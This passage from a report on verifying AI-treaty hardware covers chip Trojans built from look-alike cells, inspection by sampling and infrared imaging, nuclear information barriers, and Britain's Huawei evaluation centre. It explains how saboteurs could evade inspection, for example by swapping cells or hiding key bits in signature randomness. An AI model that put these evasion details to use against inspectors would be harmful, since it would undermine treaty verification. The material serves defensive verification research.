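To separate these explanations, they averaged out the blur by lining up 50 examples of each type of cell and keeping only the vias that appeared in most of them. They then compared every pair of cells that had the same width but different functions, and scored each pair by the share of vias that coincided. If 12 of 16 vias line up, the score is 0.75.

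Most pairs were easy to tell apart. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older generations and 0.5 for the 28-nanometre chip. But the 28-nanometre library contained five pairs with identical via patterns, and the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries contained one each. The 65-nanometre library had no identical pair, though some pairs were nearly identical. Most of these look-alikes have opposite functions, such as passing a signal on and reversing it. Swapping them can therefore change what a circuit does without leaving a visible trace in these images. On paper, the researchers used such swaps to disable a security check in Ibex, OpenTitan's core.

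They also built a better detector. Puschner and colleagues flagged a cell if it fitted its own reference badly, and dust can cause a bad fit. Dorschel and colleagues flag a cell only if another reference fits it better. This caught all 24 replaced cells in the original experiment, including the three that the blue team had missed. Dorschel and colleagues write that false alarms fell on three of the four chips, but their own figures show a fall on only two:

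| False alarms for replaced cells | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puschner and colleagues | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Dorschel and colleagues | 30 | over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

The software misidentified bright flaws in the 65-nanometre images as vias, which caused the jump there. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods together because the two fail for different reasons.

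The perfect score is weak evidence that the method would catch a deliberate attack, because the forty changes were random. When the researchers tested the new method on the most similar pairs, it mostly failed on the identical ones, which was unavoidable. Even in the 65-nanometre library, it missed roughly half of the exchanges for two of the ten most similar pairs.

Designers can remove this weakness before manufacture by telling the design software not to use the look-alike cells. A saboteur in the factory can still insert one, but it will not look like any cell in the design. For the 28-nanometre library, this meant banning nine types of cell, which increased the chip's area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. Someone has to examine each library only once, which took less than a day on a laptop and two to four hours of a person's time. With an open manufacturing kit, the researchers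 could read the via positions from the kit instead of dissecting a chip. A treaty project that ordered its own chip could adopt this rule at once, but a Verifier who inspects chips already on sale cannot.

Dorschel and colleagues consider only an attacker who exchanges cells from the foundry's own library, for instance by altering the layout file on its way to the factory. They exclude a foundry that changes the manufacturing process, because no practical defence exists against an unrestricted attacker. Under a treaty, however, one of the two governments may control the foundry. Some electron-microscope techniques can reveal dopant-level Trojans, which leave the shapes on the chip unchanged, but the researchers expect that applying these techniques evenly to a whole chip would be costly and difficult.

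They also predict that cells will become harder to distinguish as transistors shrink further. Their evidence stops at 28 nanometres, where it covers only one cell library. Work on newer technology has concentrated on the stage before manufacture. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, for example, 23 designers tried to harden 7-nanometre layouts against Trojans, and even the best layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

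### How many chips to take apart

A scan that destroys the chip can cover only a sample, so inspectors face the same sum as with Cankaya and colleagues' falsified records. If a share *f* of the chips is altered, and inspectors choose *n* at random and scan them perfectly, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

To have a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip, inspectors need a random sample of 299 chips if 1% are altered and 2,995 if 0.1% are. These figures assume that the sample is a small fraction of all the chips.

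If a scan recognises an altered chip with probability *s*, the formula uses *s* × *f* instead of *f*. The table gives the number of chips needed for a 95% chance of detection. Its last column covers the shortcut of stripping each copy to a different layer, assuming the chip has 20 layers and the Trojan shows in only one.

| Share of chips altered | Perfect scan | Scan that recognises half | One layer in 20 scanned per chip |
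|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 598 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 5,990 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 59,914 |

A larger sample makes up for chance misses, such as those caused by dust on a cell, but not for changes that the scan always misses. A Trojan made of look-alike cells has an *s* close to zero under the microscope used in these experiments, and inspectors could dissect every chip in the data centre without finding it. A capable saboteur would look for this kind of change, so inspectors should spend money on making such changes detectable before paying for larger samples.

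Imaging the 28-nanometre chip took 36 hours. At that rate, one microscope would need about 15 months to image 299 chips and 12 years to image 2,995. Ten microscopes would finish the smaller sample in six weeks. Governments could afford that for a small security chip, but they would also have to order hundreds or thousands of spare devices to destroy.

Random sampling is unlikely to catch a saboteur who alters only a few chips. If a saboteur alters ten of a data centre's 100,000 devices, destroying 2,995 at random gives about a 26% chance of finding at least one of the ten, even if every scan is perfect. If the saboteur alters only one device, the chance is 3%, and inspectors would have to destroy 95,000 devices to raise it to 95%. The sample must also come from the devices in use. A supplier who knows which ones the inspectors will take, or who delivers the altered ones afterwards, can avoid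 detection completely. Both states would therefore have to take part in the random selection. There are precedents for this in nuclear arms control.

Huang rejects random sampling altogether. He argues that nobody would check the signatures on only a random sample of the software they install, and that one bad server in a thousand can be enough to undermine a cloud company's security. Under a treaty, sampling would protect the Verifier much better than the Prover. A Prover that wants to hide a large training run needs false reports from many devices, because each device has its own key and reports only on its own machine. If 1,000 of 100,000 devices had to report falsely, scanning 299 at random without error would probably expose the scheme. But one altered device beside the right server might be enough to steal a model from the Prover, and no practical sample would be likely to find it.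 The Prover therefore has to rely on controlling what the devices can transmit.

### Infrared light through the back of the chip

Inspectors could check every device if the inspection left the chip working. Silicon blocks visible light but lets some infrared through. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023), Huang shines infrared light through the back of a chip that is already on its circuit board. The light reflects off the metal layers closest to the transistors, and a camera records the image. Earlier researchers had done this with a laser instrument that costs about a million dollars, but Huang uses an ordinary digital camera with its infrared-blocking filter removed.

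Because the chip stays on the board, inspectors could examine it shortly before use, which shortens the time between checking the chip and relying on it. But the images are much coarser than those from an electron microscope, so a changed logic cell would not stand out.

*On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (Huang, bunniestudios blog, May 2026) examines what coarse infrared images can rule out. Huang looks for hidden memory in the Baochip-1x, a mostly open 22-nanometre chip that he helped to design. Secure devices often start by erasing or hashing all their memory so that no malicious code can survive there. A few kilobytes of undeclared memory would escape this step. They would not noticeably change the chip's size or power use, and they could stay switched off until software sent a secret sequence.

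Individual memory cells are too small for the camera, but each block of memory also needs much larger supporting circuits. In one block, Huang could count 16 column circuits on each side of a central strip. The total of 32 matches the source code, which describes the block as storing 1,024 words of 32 bits. He could also check that the number of blocks on the chip matched the code. An extra block or column would be plainly visible, even with home equipment.

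Extra memory rows are harder to spot. Adding them by changing the netlist requires more address circuitry and changes the block's size, which Huang thinks an inspector would notice. But someone inside the factory who can redesign the memory cells might fit in a row without leaving a mark visible in infrared. He thinks this would probably be detectable at 22 nanometres but doesn't rule out a row going unnoticed. Inspection would reduce the room for hidden memory from several kilobytes to a few dozen bytes at most.

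Huang regards the remaining risk as tiny, since a saboteur would also have to hide the logic that uses the hidden bytes. The risk deserves more weight in a verification chip because many signing keys are only 32 bytes long, and Huang notes that one row of memory could hold a copy of a key. Inspectors could examine a suspicious block with an electron microscope, but that would destroy the chip.

Inspecting every device with an unreliable method can be more likely to find tampering than inspecting a few with a reliable one. Suppose that one device in a batch of 100,000 is altered in a way that infrared inspection recognises half the time. Inspecting the whole batch gives a 50% chance of finding it, while dissecting 2,995 devices gives a 3% chance, even if dissection always detects the alteration. Dissection does better for changes to single logic cells, because infrared inspection would recognise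 almost none of them. Inspectors would therefore want to take infrared pictures of every device and dissect a random sample. Infrared inspection also requires a package that leaves the back of the silicon exposed, which is easy to specify for a new security chip but awkward for an AI accelerator, where the cooler usually covers that side.

X-rays can show more detail without destroying the chip. Huang mentions work at the Swiss Light Source, a particle accelerator, that imaged an Intel processor down to its gates. The instrument fills a building, so the chip would have to travel there and back, which would again leave a gap between checking the chip and using it. Ordinary X-ray machines show wires and solder well but silicon poorly, so from above, a package with a second chip hidden inside may differ only in having slightly longer wires.

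### Chips with less to check

Huang concludes that complexity makes devices harder to verify, and that a device has to be simple enough for its users to inspect. Hobbyists have built a copy of the 6502, a processor from the 1970s, out of separate transistors that anyone can see and test, but it runs at 50 kilohertz. Features of 500 nanometres would still be visible under an ordinary optical microscope. Huang estimates that a chip with features of that size could run at about 100 megahertz, the same speed as Earl Grey, but with only a couple of kilobytes of working memory, compared with Earl Grey's 128 kilobytes.

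In 2019, Andrew "bunnie" Huang compromised by using an FPGA in Betrusted, a hand-held communicator he was designing for people such as journalists and activists. He wanted its users to be able to compile its processor themselves. This lets them check the processor closer to the moment of use, because it is a file that they can build from source code and then hash.

Huang also gives a demonstration that supports Petrie and Aarne's later argument that a Trojan aimed at one spot in an FPGA will probably miss. He shows two versions of the same processor that differ only in a stored version number, yet the software placed many registers in different positions. Changing one random setting has the same effect. To be sure of success, a saboteur would have to alter the whole array, which would make the chip noticeably larger, so inspectors could measure the chip instead of searching it.

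In 2019 the software that produces the configuration file for Huang's preferred FPGA was still partly closed, and he worried that a future update from the manufacturer might insert a backdoor. He hoped that a project documenting what each bit in the file does would help. Even before every bit is understood, a user can notice a change in a bit that had never changed before. The FPGA also has built-in features for reading out its contents, so a checker would have to confirm that the file locks those features.

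Huang's procedure for installing keys would suit two states that distrust the manufacturer:

1. The FPGA starts with an unencrypted configuration, which contains no keys and which anyone can inspect.
2. It generates its own keys from physical noise, preferably mixed with random numbers from outside.
3. It inserts the keys into its configuration, encrypts the result and stores it.
4. It burns the encryption key into its own fuses and permanently disables both reading back the configuration and starting from an unencrypted one.

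Inspectors from both states could attend, check the file before step 2 and record the new public key at the end. No factory would ever hold the private key.

The FPGA uses about five to ten times as much power as a custom chip and runs at about 100 megahertz. The extra power matters for a battery-powered device but hardly at all in a data centre. A more serious problem is that researchers have published an attack on the encryption in this family of FPGAs. The attack takes about a day, 1.6 million specially chosen inputs and direct access to the chip. Huang finds this acceptable because a customs officer will not have the device for a day. But a Prover will have it for years, so a treaty version would need an FPGA without this flaw, or a casing that erases the key when someone tries to reach the chip's connections.

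## Information barriers: trusted measuring equipment in nuclear arms control

Nuclear laboratories have worked since the late 1980s on a problem much like that of the verification chip. A state that has agreed to take plutonium out of its weapons programme might present a sealed container and declare that it holds plutonium from a warhead. Inspectors could check this with a radiation detector, but the full reading would also reveal details of the weapon's design, which no nuclear-armed state would accept. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids such states to help others acquire nuclear weapons, so they could not share the reading with an international inspector.

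An information barrier takes the full reading, keeps it inside a closed system and displays only an agreed answer, such as a green light for yes or a red light for no. Arms-control specialists call the Prover the host and the Verifier the inspector. Several prototypes work in the laboratory, but Kütt and Glaser (2019) concluded in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that after almost thirty years of research nobody had demonstrated a barrier that satisfied both sides.

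MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, distinguish certification, in which the host makes sure that the equipment leaks no secrets, from authentication, in which the inspector makes sure that its lights reflect what is really in the container. Either is fairly easy alone, but they conflict because each side wants to be the last to examine the machine in private, and the host will not let an inspector open a machine that has just measured a warhead. According to Glaser in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), the inspector's problem is that a host that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can make the light turn green whenever it likes.

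The two sides nevertheless want much the same design. MacArthur and colleagues list simplicity, separate modules, complete documentation, as few functions as possible and no stored secrets once the power is off. They also advise each side to refuse "black boxes", or parts it does not fully understand. Neither state could then accept OpenTitan's current chip, because the designs of its memories and its source of random noise are not public.

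### Who brings the equipment

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, mostly avoids the problem by bringing its own instruments. According to MacArthur and colleagues, in most inspections the IAEA designs, builds and authenticates the equipment, and the host can then certify it. This works when the readings are not secret.

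The Trilateral Initiative needed a way to check material whose readings were secret. Nicholas (2023), in *A retrospective paper looking back 25 years at the U.S.-RF-IAEA Trilateral Initiative*, dates its launch to September 1996, when the Russian atomic energy minister, the American energy secretary and the head of the IAEA met in Vienna. The IAEA was to monitor material that the two countries no longer needed for weapons and confirm that it was never returned to weapons use. According to Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, a joint working group reduced each plutonium measurement to three questions: whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more of it than a threshold set for that site.

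The group found it harder to decide who should supply the machine. If the IAEA did, American and Russian officials would examine it by methods they would not disclose. They might reject it without giving a reason, or keep it. If they accepted it, the IAEA would have to check that they had not altered it. The group concluded that all three parties would have to jointly design, build, test and keep authenticating the equipment.

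They never put this into practice. In 2002 the American and Russian governments declared the study complete, and no state has placed material under the scheme. Thomas Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the Initiative, says that elections had brought in new administrations in both countries, which called the effort a success and abandoned it. The IAEA therefore has no tested procedure from the Initiative for authenticating a machine that a nuclear-armed host has also had in its possession.

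### The machine at Sarov

The American and Russian laboratories continued without the IAEA and finished a measuring system called the AVNG. All three parties took part in the initial design, the United States paid, and VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear institute in Sarov, built it (Smith and Macarthur, *AVNG*, 2019). One detector measures gamma rays, whose energies identify the types of plutonium atom, and another counts neutrons to work out the plutonium's mass. Three lights show whether the container holds plutonium, whether it holds more than 2 kilograms, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as in weapons-grade material.

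*AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) explains how American and Russian scientists made a closed machine testable. In its secure mode, the AVNG shows only indicator lights. In its open mode, used for material that is not secret, a monitor also shows the full measurements so that observers can compare them with the lights. This comparison is useful only if the machine behaves the same way in both modes, so the designers used two computers. The control computer reads sensors that show which kind of container is inside. The measurement computer does the calculations and cannot receive data from the control computer, so it cannot adjust its results to the mode.

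*AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes the three-day test in June 2009. The Russian operators worked in a secure area while the American observers stayed in a conference room. Each afternoon, the observers watched a video of that morning's work. To check that the video was genuine, they handed over an unpredictable object each day, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in the recording. They also asked the operators by telephone to smile and wave at the camera. These objects served the same purpose as the random number that a Verifier sends before attestation.

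The machine measured three plutonium sources with known properties and a decoy that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. At one point, the observers chose the next source. The operators then filled in the grooves that marked one container as unclassified, and the machine measured the same source again in secure mode. They also opened a door during a secure measurement, cut the power and pressed the emergency stop. The lights were correct every time, and the machine shut itself down after each interruption. The account lists no measurement of a fourth source, whose mass of 2 kilograms and ratio of 0.1 were exactly at the thresholds, where an error is most likely.

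The test is good evidence that an honest AVNG works but much weaker evidence that a dishonest one would have failed. The Americans knew the design well but watched the machine only on video. Russian laboratories had made, measured and sealed the reference plutonium, and the Americans had checked the analysis of the data. The one-way link also does not prevent the control computer from treating secret items differently. If that computer drives the lights, as the published diagram suggests, an inspector would have to examine its software and hardware closely. Russian visitors had more access at an earlier American demonstration. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*, they chose a sample for a repeat measurement and then examined the equipment up close.

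### Choosing one copy to use and one to take apart

Neither demonstration let the guests pick a machine at random. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues (2010), in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, explain how this could work, and the 2012 paper turns it into a full procedure:

1. Both sides design the machine together, and each keeps an identical reference copy.
2. The host certifies several copies in private.
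3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the measurement and at least one more to take home. The rest stay under joint seal as spares.
4. The inspector takes the second copy apart at home, with as much time and equipment as it likes.
5. Both sides test the first copy together in the host's building.
6. They measure the warhead with it.

The host is the last to examine the machine in private, and the inspector never has to open one that has measured a warhead. Suppose the host presents ten copies, and the inspector randomly chooses one for the measurement and another to take home and dismantle. If the host has rigged one copy, it succeeds only if the inspector chooses that copy for the measurement, a 10% chance. If it has rigged five, its chance of success rises to 28%, but the inspector has a 50% chance of taking a rigged copy home. These figures assume that the inspector recognises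 a rigged copy when taking it apart.

Random selection also depends on nobody changing the chosen machine afterwards, which MacArthur and colleagues consider the hard part. The machine may be large and far inside the host's territory, and the inspector has to be sure that it is still the same one when it is used. They suggest building it from modules that are small enough to carry home but too large for someone to swap unnoticed. Their example is a neutron detector made of six separate slabs. They warn that random selection only moves the checking to a better time and place, though it is often seen as a cure-all. As of 2012, nobody had closely studied what random selection would cost or how it would work in practice.

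### A barrier that two unequal partners designed

Britain has nuclear weapons and Norway does not, so anything Britain taught Norway about warheads could breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The two countries nevertheless began designing an information barrier together in 2007. According to the UK government, they first used cobalt-60 instead of weapons material so that both teams could discuss every technical problem freely.

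*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by the governments of Norway and the United Kingdom, describes a light, battery-powered device built from standard electronic parts. It reports only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 in a sample is above an agreed threshold. The team wrote the software in both the programming language Ada and assembly code, which is closer to the machine's own instructions, to find out whether one version was easier to authenticate. In 2012 they tested the device on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, with European inspectors present. They then changed it to improve its accuracy and tested the new method in 2014.

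Even so, the two governments call the device a research tool and say that several factors would make it hard to use in the field. Some of these had come up in an exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010, where Norwegians played inspectors visiting a fictional nuclear-armed state. The hosts refused to provide building plans or explain how the warhead container was made, so the inspectors could not judge whether their seals and detector would work on it, or whether the host could feed the detector a false signal. Fire and explosives rules also cut the inspectors' time and made it harder for them to communicate with each other. They left without a workable plan for inspections.

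According to a UK government presentation (2012), the host in that exercise would have supplied and operated the barrier, but it agreed to random selection and confirmatory inspection. Because this was a familiarisation visit, the inspectors only planned how to use a barrier and did not carry out the random selection. *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies* (Syed, Hustveit and colleagues, 2021) reports that Norwegian researchers have since tried the barrier's method on used reactor fuel. This was also research, and the project has not produced a device that a treaty relies on.

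### A processor older than the problem

Kütt and Glaser think that the designers of earlier barriers talked about simplicity but mostly failed to achieve it. Their comparison includes these systems:

| Barrier | Processor | Clock speed | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| American system from the Trilateral period (AMS/IB) | Intel 386SX and 486DX | 25 and 66 MHz | ROM-DOS and Windows |
| UK–Norway device | ATmega 2560 | 16 MHz | Custom |
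| Princeton's first prototype (IBX) | Xilinx Zynq-7010 | 866 MHz | Linux |
| Princeton's second prototype (IBX II) | MOS 6502 | 1 MHz | Apple IIe ROM |

The last of these is an Apple IIe home computer from the early 1980s with two added circuit cards. Its processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors. Hobbyists have copied it in separate transistors, and enthusiasts have photographed and published the entire circuit. Kütt and Glaser give two reasons to trust it. Its capacity is so small that hiding extra functions in it would be very difficult, and its makers could not plausibly have built in a weakness useful against inspection equipment that nobody had yet thought of.

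The prototype compares an item with a reference, called a template, instead of measuring agreed properties. A detector records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes, and the software sorts them by energy into 12 broad bands. It then adds up the differences:

χ² = sum over the 12 bands of (*M* − *T*)² / *T*

Here *M* is the count in a band and *T* is the template's count. If the template has 10,000 counts in a band, an item with 10,100 adds 1 to the total and an item with 10,500 adds 25. An item passes if its total is below a limit that the two states would negotiate, which the researchers provisionally set at 100. They measured a cobalt-60 source 150 times, then measured the same source with a little caesium-137 added another 150 times, and the totals clearly separated the two. The program is about 4,000 bytes, short enough for a reviewer to read in full.

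The 6502's age does not rule out tampering, because a company still makes the chip and a host could commission an altered version with an old date printed on it. Kütt and Glaser suggest confirming the age of the parts or comparing the chip with the known circuit by X-ray. The chip's features are 8 micrometres wide, sixteen times the size that Huang expects to see under an ordinary optical microscope, so comparing circuits should be much easier than on a modern chip. But the cards also carry newer commercial parts, including the converter that turns the detector's pulses into numbers, and a Trojan in the converter could falsify the data before it reached the processor.

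A template is also a secret that someone has to store. Glaser shows a 12-number template from a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball, and notes that even these numbers would normally count as highly sensitive if they came from a warhead. The published tests used weak laboratory sources, so no nuclear-armed state has yet had to decide whether to let the machine measure a weapon.

### What a verification chip could borrow

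The closest match in AI is the program that reads the Prover's log in an enclave and reports only whether any training run exceeded the limit. This program is an information barrier in software, limited to one agreed answer. A machine as slow as the 6502 could not hash the Prover's data at a useful speed, but it could filter the final output, passing on one yes or no and blocking everything else. This would reassure the Prover that nothing else was leaving, though the Verifier would still have to trust the machines that computed the answer.

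The best-supported lesson is that adversaries can design equipment together, though it takes a great deal of effort. Luke (2010) draws this conclusion from the Russian–American work in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*. The two teams met twice a year in the early stages and held monthly calls, but Luke thinks they needed more contact. The project took so long that many of the staff changed, partly because of decisions about budgets and policy. The narrow task helped, since the teams knew from the start which three properties they would measure and that all three needed a barrier.

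Luke considers general research on advanced information barriers a waste of resources, because a barrier makes sense only for a particular measurement under a particular treaty. Mayhew draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Trilateral Initiative, which lost political support before the technical work was finished, and wants laboratories to keep working between agreements. For AI, states could combine both approaches. Any treaty would need a root of trust, a fully published layout and a tested way to compare chips with it, so work on these can start now. The rules that the device checks and the data it needs to see depend on the treaty and can wait. Norway's experience as inspector suggests that early work on network taps is also limited, since a Verifier cannot judge a tap without knowing which cables enter the building and what else is connected to them.

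Random selection protects the Prover poorly in a data centre, although it works better at a warhead inspection. At an inspection, the host may present ten copies of a device and use only one, so a single rigged copy will probably never be used. In a data centre, nearly every device goes into service, so a single rigged one will almost certainly be used.

### Why a chip in a data centre is harder

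The nuclear measuring devices did not need to process data quickly. The Apple IIe prototype could take in at most about 20,000 gamma rays a second, stored as one byte each, while an AI accelerator's network card can carry five million times as much data. A processor simple enough to check transistor by transistor cannot handle that rate, so it would need a faster engine beside it, as OpenTitan would.

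A barrier also outputs very little. Three lights reveal at most three bits per measurement, and both sides can see them. A signed report is hundreds of bytes long, and some signature methods include a random number that the device chooses. A malicious device could hide part of a stolen key in that number. The states would need a signature method that gives the device no such choice, or would have to let the Prover supply some of the randomness.

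An information barrier needs no secret to prove its identity, because inspectors stand near it or at least telephone the people who do. A device that reports remotely for years needs a private key that the Prover cannot extract, which conflicts with MacArthur and colleagues' rule that the equipment should hold no secrets when it is switched off. A key that the chip regenerates at each start, as in Sanctum, would come closer to meeting the rule.

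The nuclear projects hardly had to deal with updates, though the British and Norwegian team had to change even their simple device after its first measurements of real plutonium. A chip connected to a network will need security fixes for as long as it is in use. After each fix, the copies the Verifier took home and examined no longer run the same software as the deployed chips. If attestation reports the hash of the new version, the Verifier can load that version on its own copies and test it without repeating the hardware inspection.

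Attestation cannot show that nobody has altered the hardware since the random selection, so over several years the Verifier would want to take some working devices out of service and dissect them. The Prover would object to these devices leaving the country because they had handled its data, just as a host objects to handing over a machine that has measured a warhead. Keeping the data only in memory that loses its contents without power would weaken that objection, though the Prover might still fear a few hidden bytes of permanent storage. Both states could dissect the devices together in the Prover's country, but the Verifier would then have to authenticate the microscopes used there.

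## Huawei in Britain and Nvidia in China: two tests of foreign hardware

American and Russian laboratories designed their nuclear measuring equipment together, but more often a government has to judge equipment that a foreign company has already built. British inspectors spent almost ten years checking the products of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, before their government banned its new 5G equipment. In 2025, China's internet regulator questioned the American company Nvidia about hidden tracking and shutdown functions in one of its AI chips.

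### Huawei's building, Britain's inspectors

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei's British subsidiary owned the centre, which had 39 staff at the end of 2019. But the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, had the final say over which products the centre examined. The head of the NCSC chaired the centre's oversight board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. The board's yearly reports, including *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020), are the main public record of the centre's work.

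The arrangement had to protect both Britain and Huawei. Staff needed the same security clearance as members of Britain's intelligence services, and recruits worked under escort until they had it. According to the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018*, three recruits failed the vetting and had to leave. Huawei, meanwhile, was letting people with British security clearance read its trade secrets. When the centre moved in 2018, British security teams assessed the new building, and Huawei's headquarters separately approved it for storing all the company's source code.

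Every year the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked whether Huawei could influence the centre through its budget, staffing or deliveries. It found mostly small lapses. In 2019 Huawei delivered five of 30 requested pieces of hardware late, and three reports on minor flaws reached the company before they reached the NCSC. The audit did not cover access to the building or its computers. A treaty laboratory would need an audit of both, since a spy would probably try those routes first.

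The centre sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time. But if a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, Huawei might have to wait for the full details, as it did once in 2019. Such a delay is reasonable when a customer is protecting its own network. Under a treaty, however, the Prover could not tell whether the Verifier was delaying to protect itself or to use the flaw in an attack.

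### Matching the code to the equipment

Engineers write source code, and a compiler turns it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the equipment runs. The inspectors in Banbury read Huawei's source code, but to find out whether it was the code running in British networks, they had to compile it themselves and compare the result with the binary Huawei had released. They aimed for binary equivalence, which allows the two files to differ as long as the inspectors can explain the differences.

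Their first attempt, in 2011, failed because Huawei had sent them only part of the code. A team at its headquarters had been picking out the code for features British phone companies had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised to supply all the code, and it finished in 2017. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced.

The inspectors then found that Huawei could not reliably reproduce its own releases. All four products they studied, each from a different part of the company, had this problem. After much work, they could rebuild one, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British phone company could install that version because it was incompatible with the rest of its network.

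In its 2019 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board traced the problem to the way Huawei built its software:

- Some compilers gave different results from the same source code, or changed their output according to settings on the computer.
- The virtual machines (simulated computers) that Huawei used for building still held files from earlier builds.
- Components with the same version number sometimes differed significantly.

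The centre and the NCSC concluded that rebuilding the process from scratch would be better than continuing to repair it. Even so, the centre had matched eight builds by the end of 2019. Huawei supplied eight matching builds in 2020, according to the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, and promised matching builds for every official release sold to British phone companies from that December. The NCSC doubted that this would last, because Huawei produced each match as a special project for Britain rather than through its normal engineering.

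Four phone companies used five versions of the same 5G base station, and the inspectors had to study each one. Huawei said that all five belonged to a worldwide product line, but the inspectors had seen no evidence of this, so they could not rely on checks done in other countries.

A verification chip should be a much easier case. It would run one small firmware image, identical on every device, and the states could refuse to approve any firmware they could not rebuild exactly. Rebuilding the firmware would check only the software, so inspectors would still have to scan and dissect chips to compare their circuits with the layout.

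### Bad engineering and limited assurance

A match also does not show that the code is of good quality. In 2018, the inspectors reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. One version of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions. A later release had only six copies but still contained code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating to 2006.

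Huawei's rules required programmers to use functions that check whether data fits before copying it. The inspectors found code that redefined a function with "safe" in its name so that it called the unsafe version. A reviewer who trusted the names would have missed this. The NCSC thought some developers might be deliberately hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

In its *2016 Annual Report*, the Oversight Board was satisfied that the centre had provided the assurance Britain needed, but the board's confidence fell as the inspectors learned more.

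| Report | Software matched to its source code | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | None | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" |
| 2018 | One product | Only "limited assurance" |
| 2019 | One product, with checks on three more unfinished | Limited assurance; new products likely to be harder to manage |
| 2020 | Eight builds | Limited assurance, as before |
| 2021 | Eight builds supplied during 2020 | Huawei had repaired many specific faults, but overall quality had not improved |

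The board lowered its assurance between 2016 and 2018 because the inspections had exposed existing problems, not necessarily because Huawei's equipment had got worse. Under a treaty, a good inspection may also reduce trust at first, and both governments would have to expect that.

The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. Huawei (2019) went further and claimed that the 2019 report confirmed its equipment had no backdoors, but the report does not support this. The NCSC's judgement covered only the defects that inspectors had found, and according to the same report, nobody could yet be confident that the inspected code was the code in use. A saboteur could also disguise a backdoor as an ordinary mistake, such as an unchecked memory copy, which an attacker can exploit whether or not it was deliberate.

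Limited assurance was still useful. Because the inspectors understood the defects fairly well, the NCSC could direct Huawei to repair dangerous ones. In 2019 it ordered the company to rewrite badly written code in its broadband equipment, but Huawei's first repair added a command that switched off some of the product's other protections.

### Why Britain removed Huawei from 5G

Poor engineering was only one cause of the ban. In January 2020, after two reports offering only limited assurance, the NCSC (2020) advised phone companies that they could still use Huawei, but only outside the sensitive core of their networks and for no more than 35% of the rest of their 5G equipment. It classed the company as a high-risk vendor because of its large share of the British market, the low quality of its engineering, American sanctions, Chinese cyber attacks on Britain, and a 2017 law under which Beijing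 could order it to act against British interests.

American sanctions then changed the equipment Huawei could supply. The first round, in May 2019, restricted its access to parts with significant American content. Huawei used stockpiled parts and replaced many others with its own designs. The NCSC thought the inspectors could handle these changes but would need to spend more time on hardware.

In May 2020 the United States extended the sanctions to chips that Huawei designed itself, if their design or manufacture relied on American technology. The NCSC considered how Huawei might respond. Breaking the sanctions was unacceptable to both Huawei and Britain, and the United States was unlikely to relent. Huawei could redesign its products around other companies' processors, but the NCSC did not trust it to do this safely, and the United States could easily block that route too. Huawei could also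 develop chip-making tools without American technology, but this would normally take decades. The inspectors would then have had to examine unfamiliar tools as well as unfamiliar products, and the NCSC thought gaining confidence in them might be impossible.

The sanctions also affected the inspections directly, because the centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on the American sanctions list. Sending the centre designs and binaries could therefore violate the sanctions. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a new company that was not on the list.

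On 14 July 2020, UK ministers announced that phone companies could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and had to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027 (*Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*).

The NCSC's published analysis supports the purchasing ban much more clearly than the removal. The NCSC advised against 5G equipment that Huawei had redesigned because of the sanctions, but its plan for managing the risk still covered 5G equipment already in use. It had also considered removing Huawei from all of Britain's fixed and mobile networks, and concluded that the disruption would be more dangerous than keeping the equipment. Removing Huawei from 5G alone was narrower and slower, and the fear that future sanctions might stop Huawei from repairing its products gave it some technical support. But the responsible minister, Oliver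 Dowden, promised Parliament a law that would make the removal irreversible. That commitment looks more political than technical, because the NCSC promised to review its advice if circumstances changed.

Outside observers disagreed about the main cause of the ban. Meyer (2020), in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment*, described the government as giving in to Washington and to many Conservative members of parliament. *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, from RUSI, a London defence think tank, attributed the decision mainly to Huawei's inability to function as a supplier under the sanctions. Both accounts are plausible, since the sanctions were a form of American pressure. The Oversight Board had no input into the decision.

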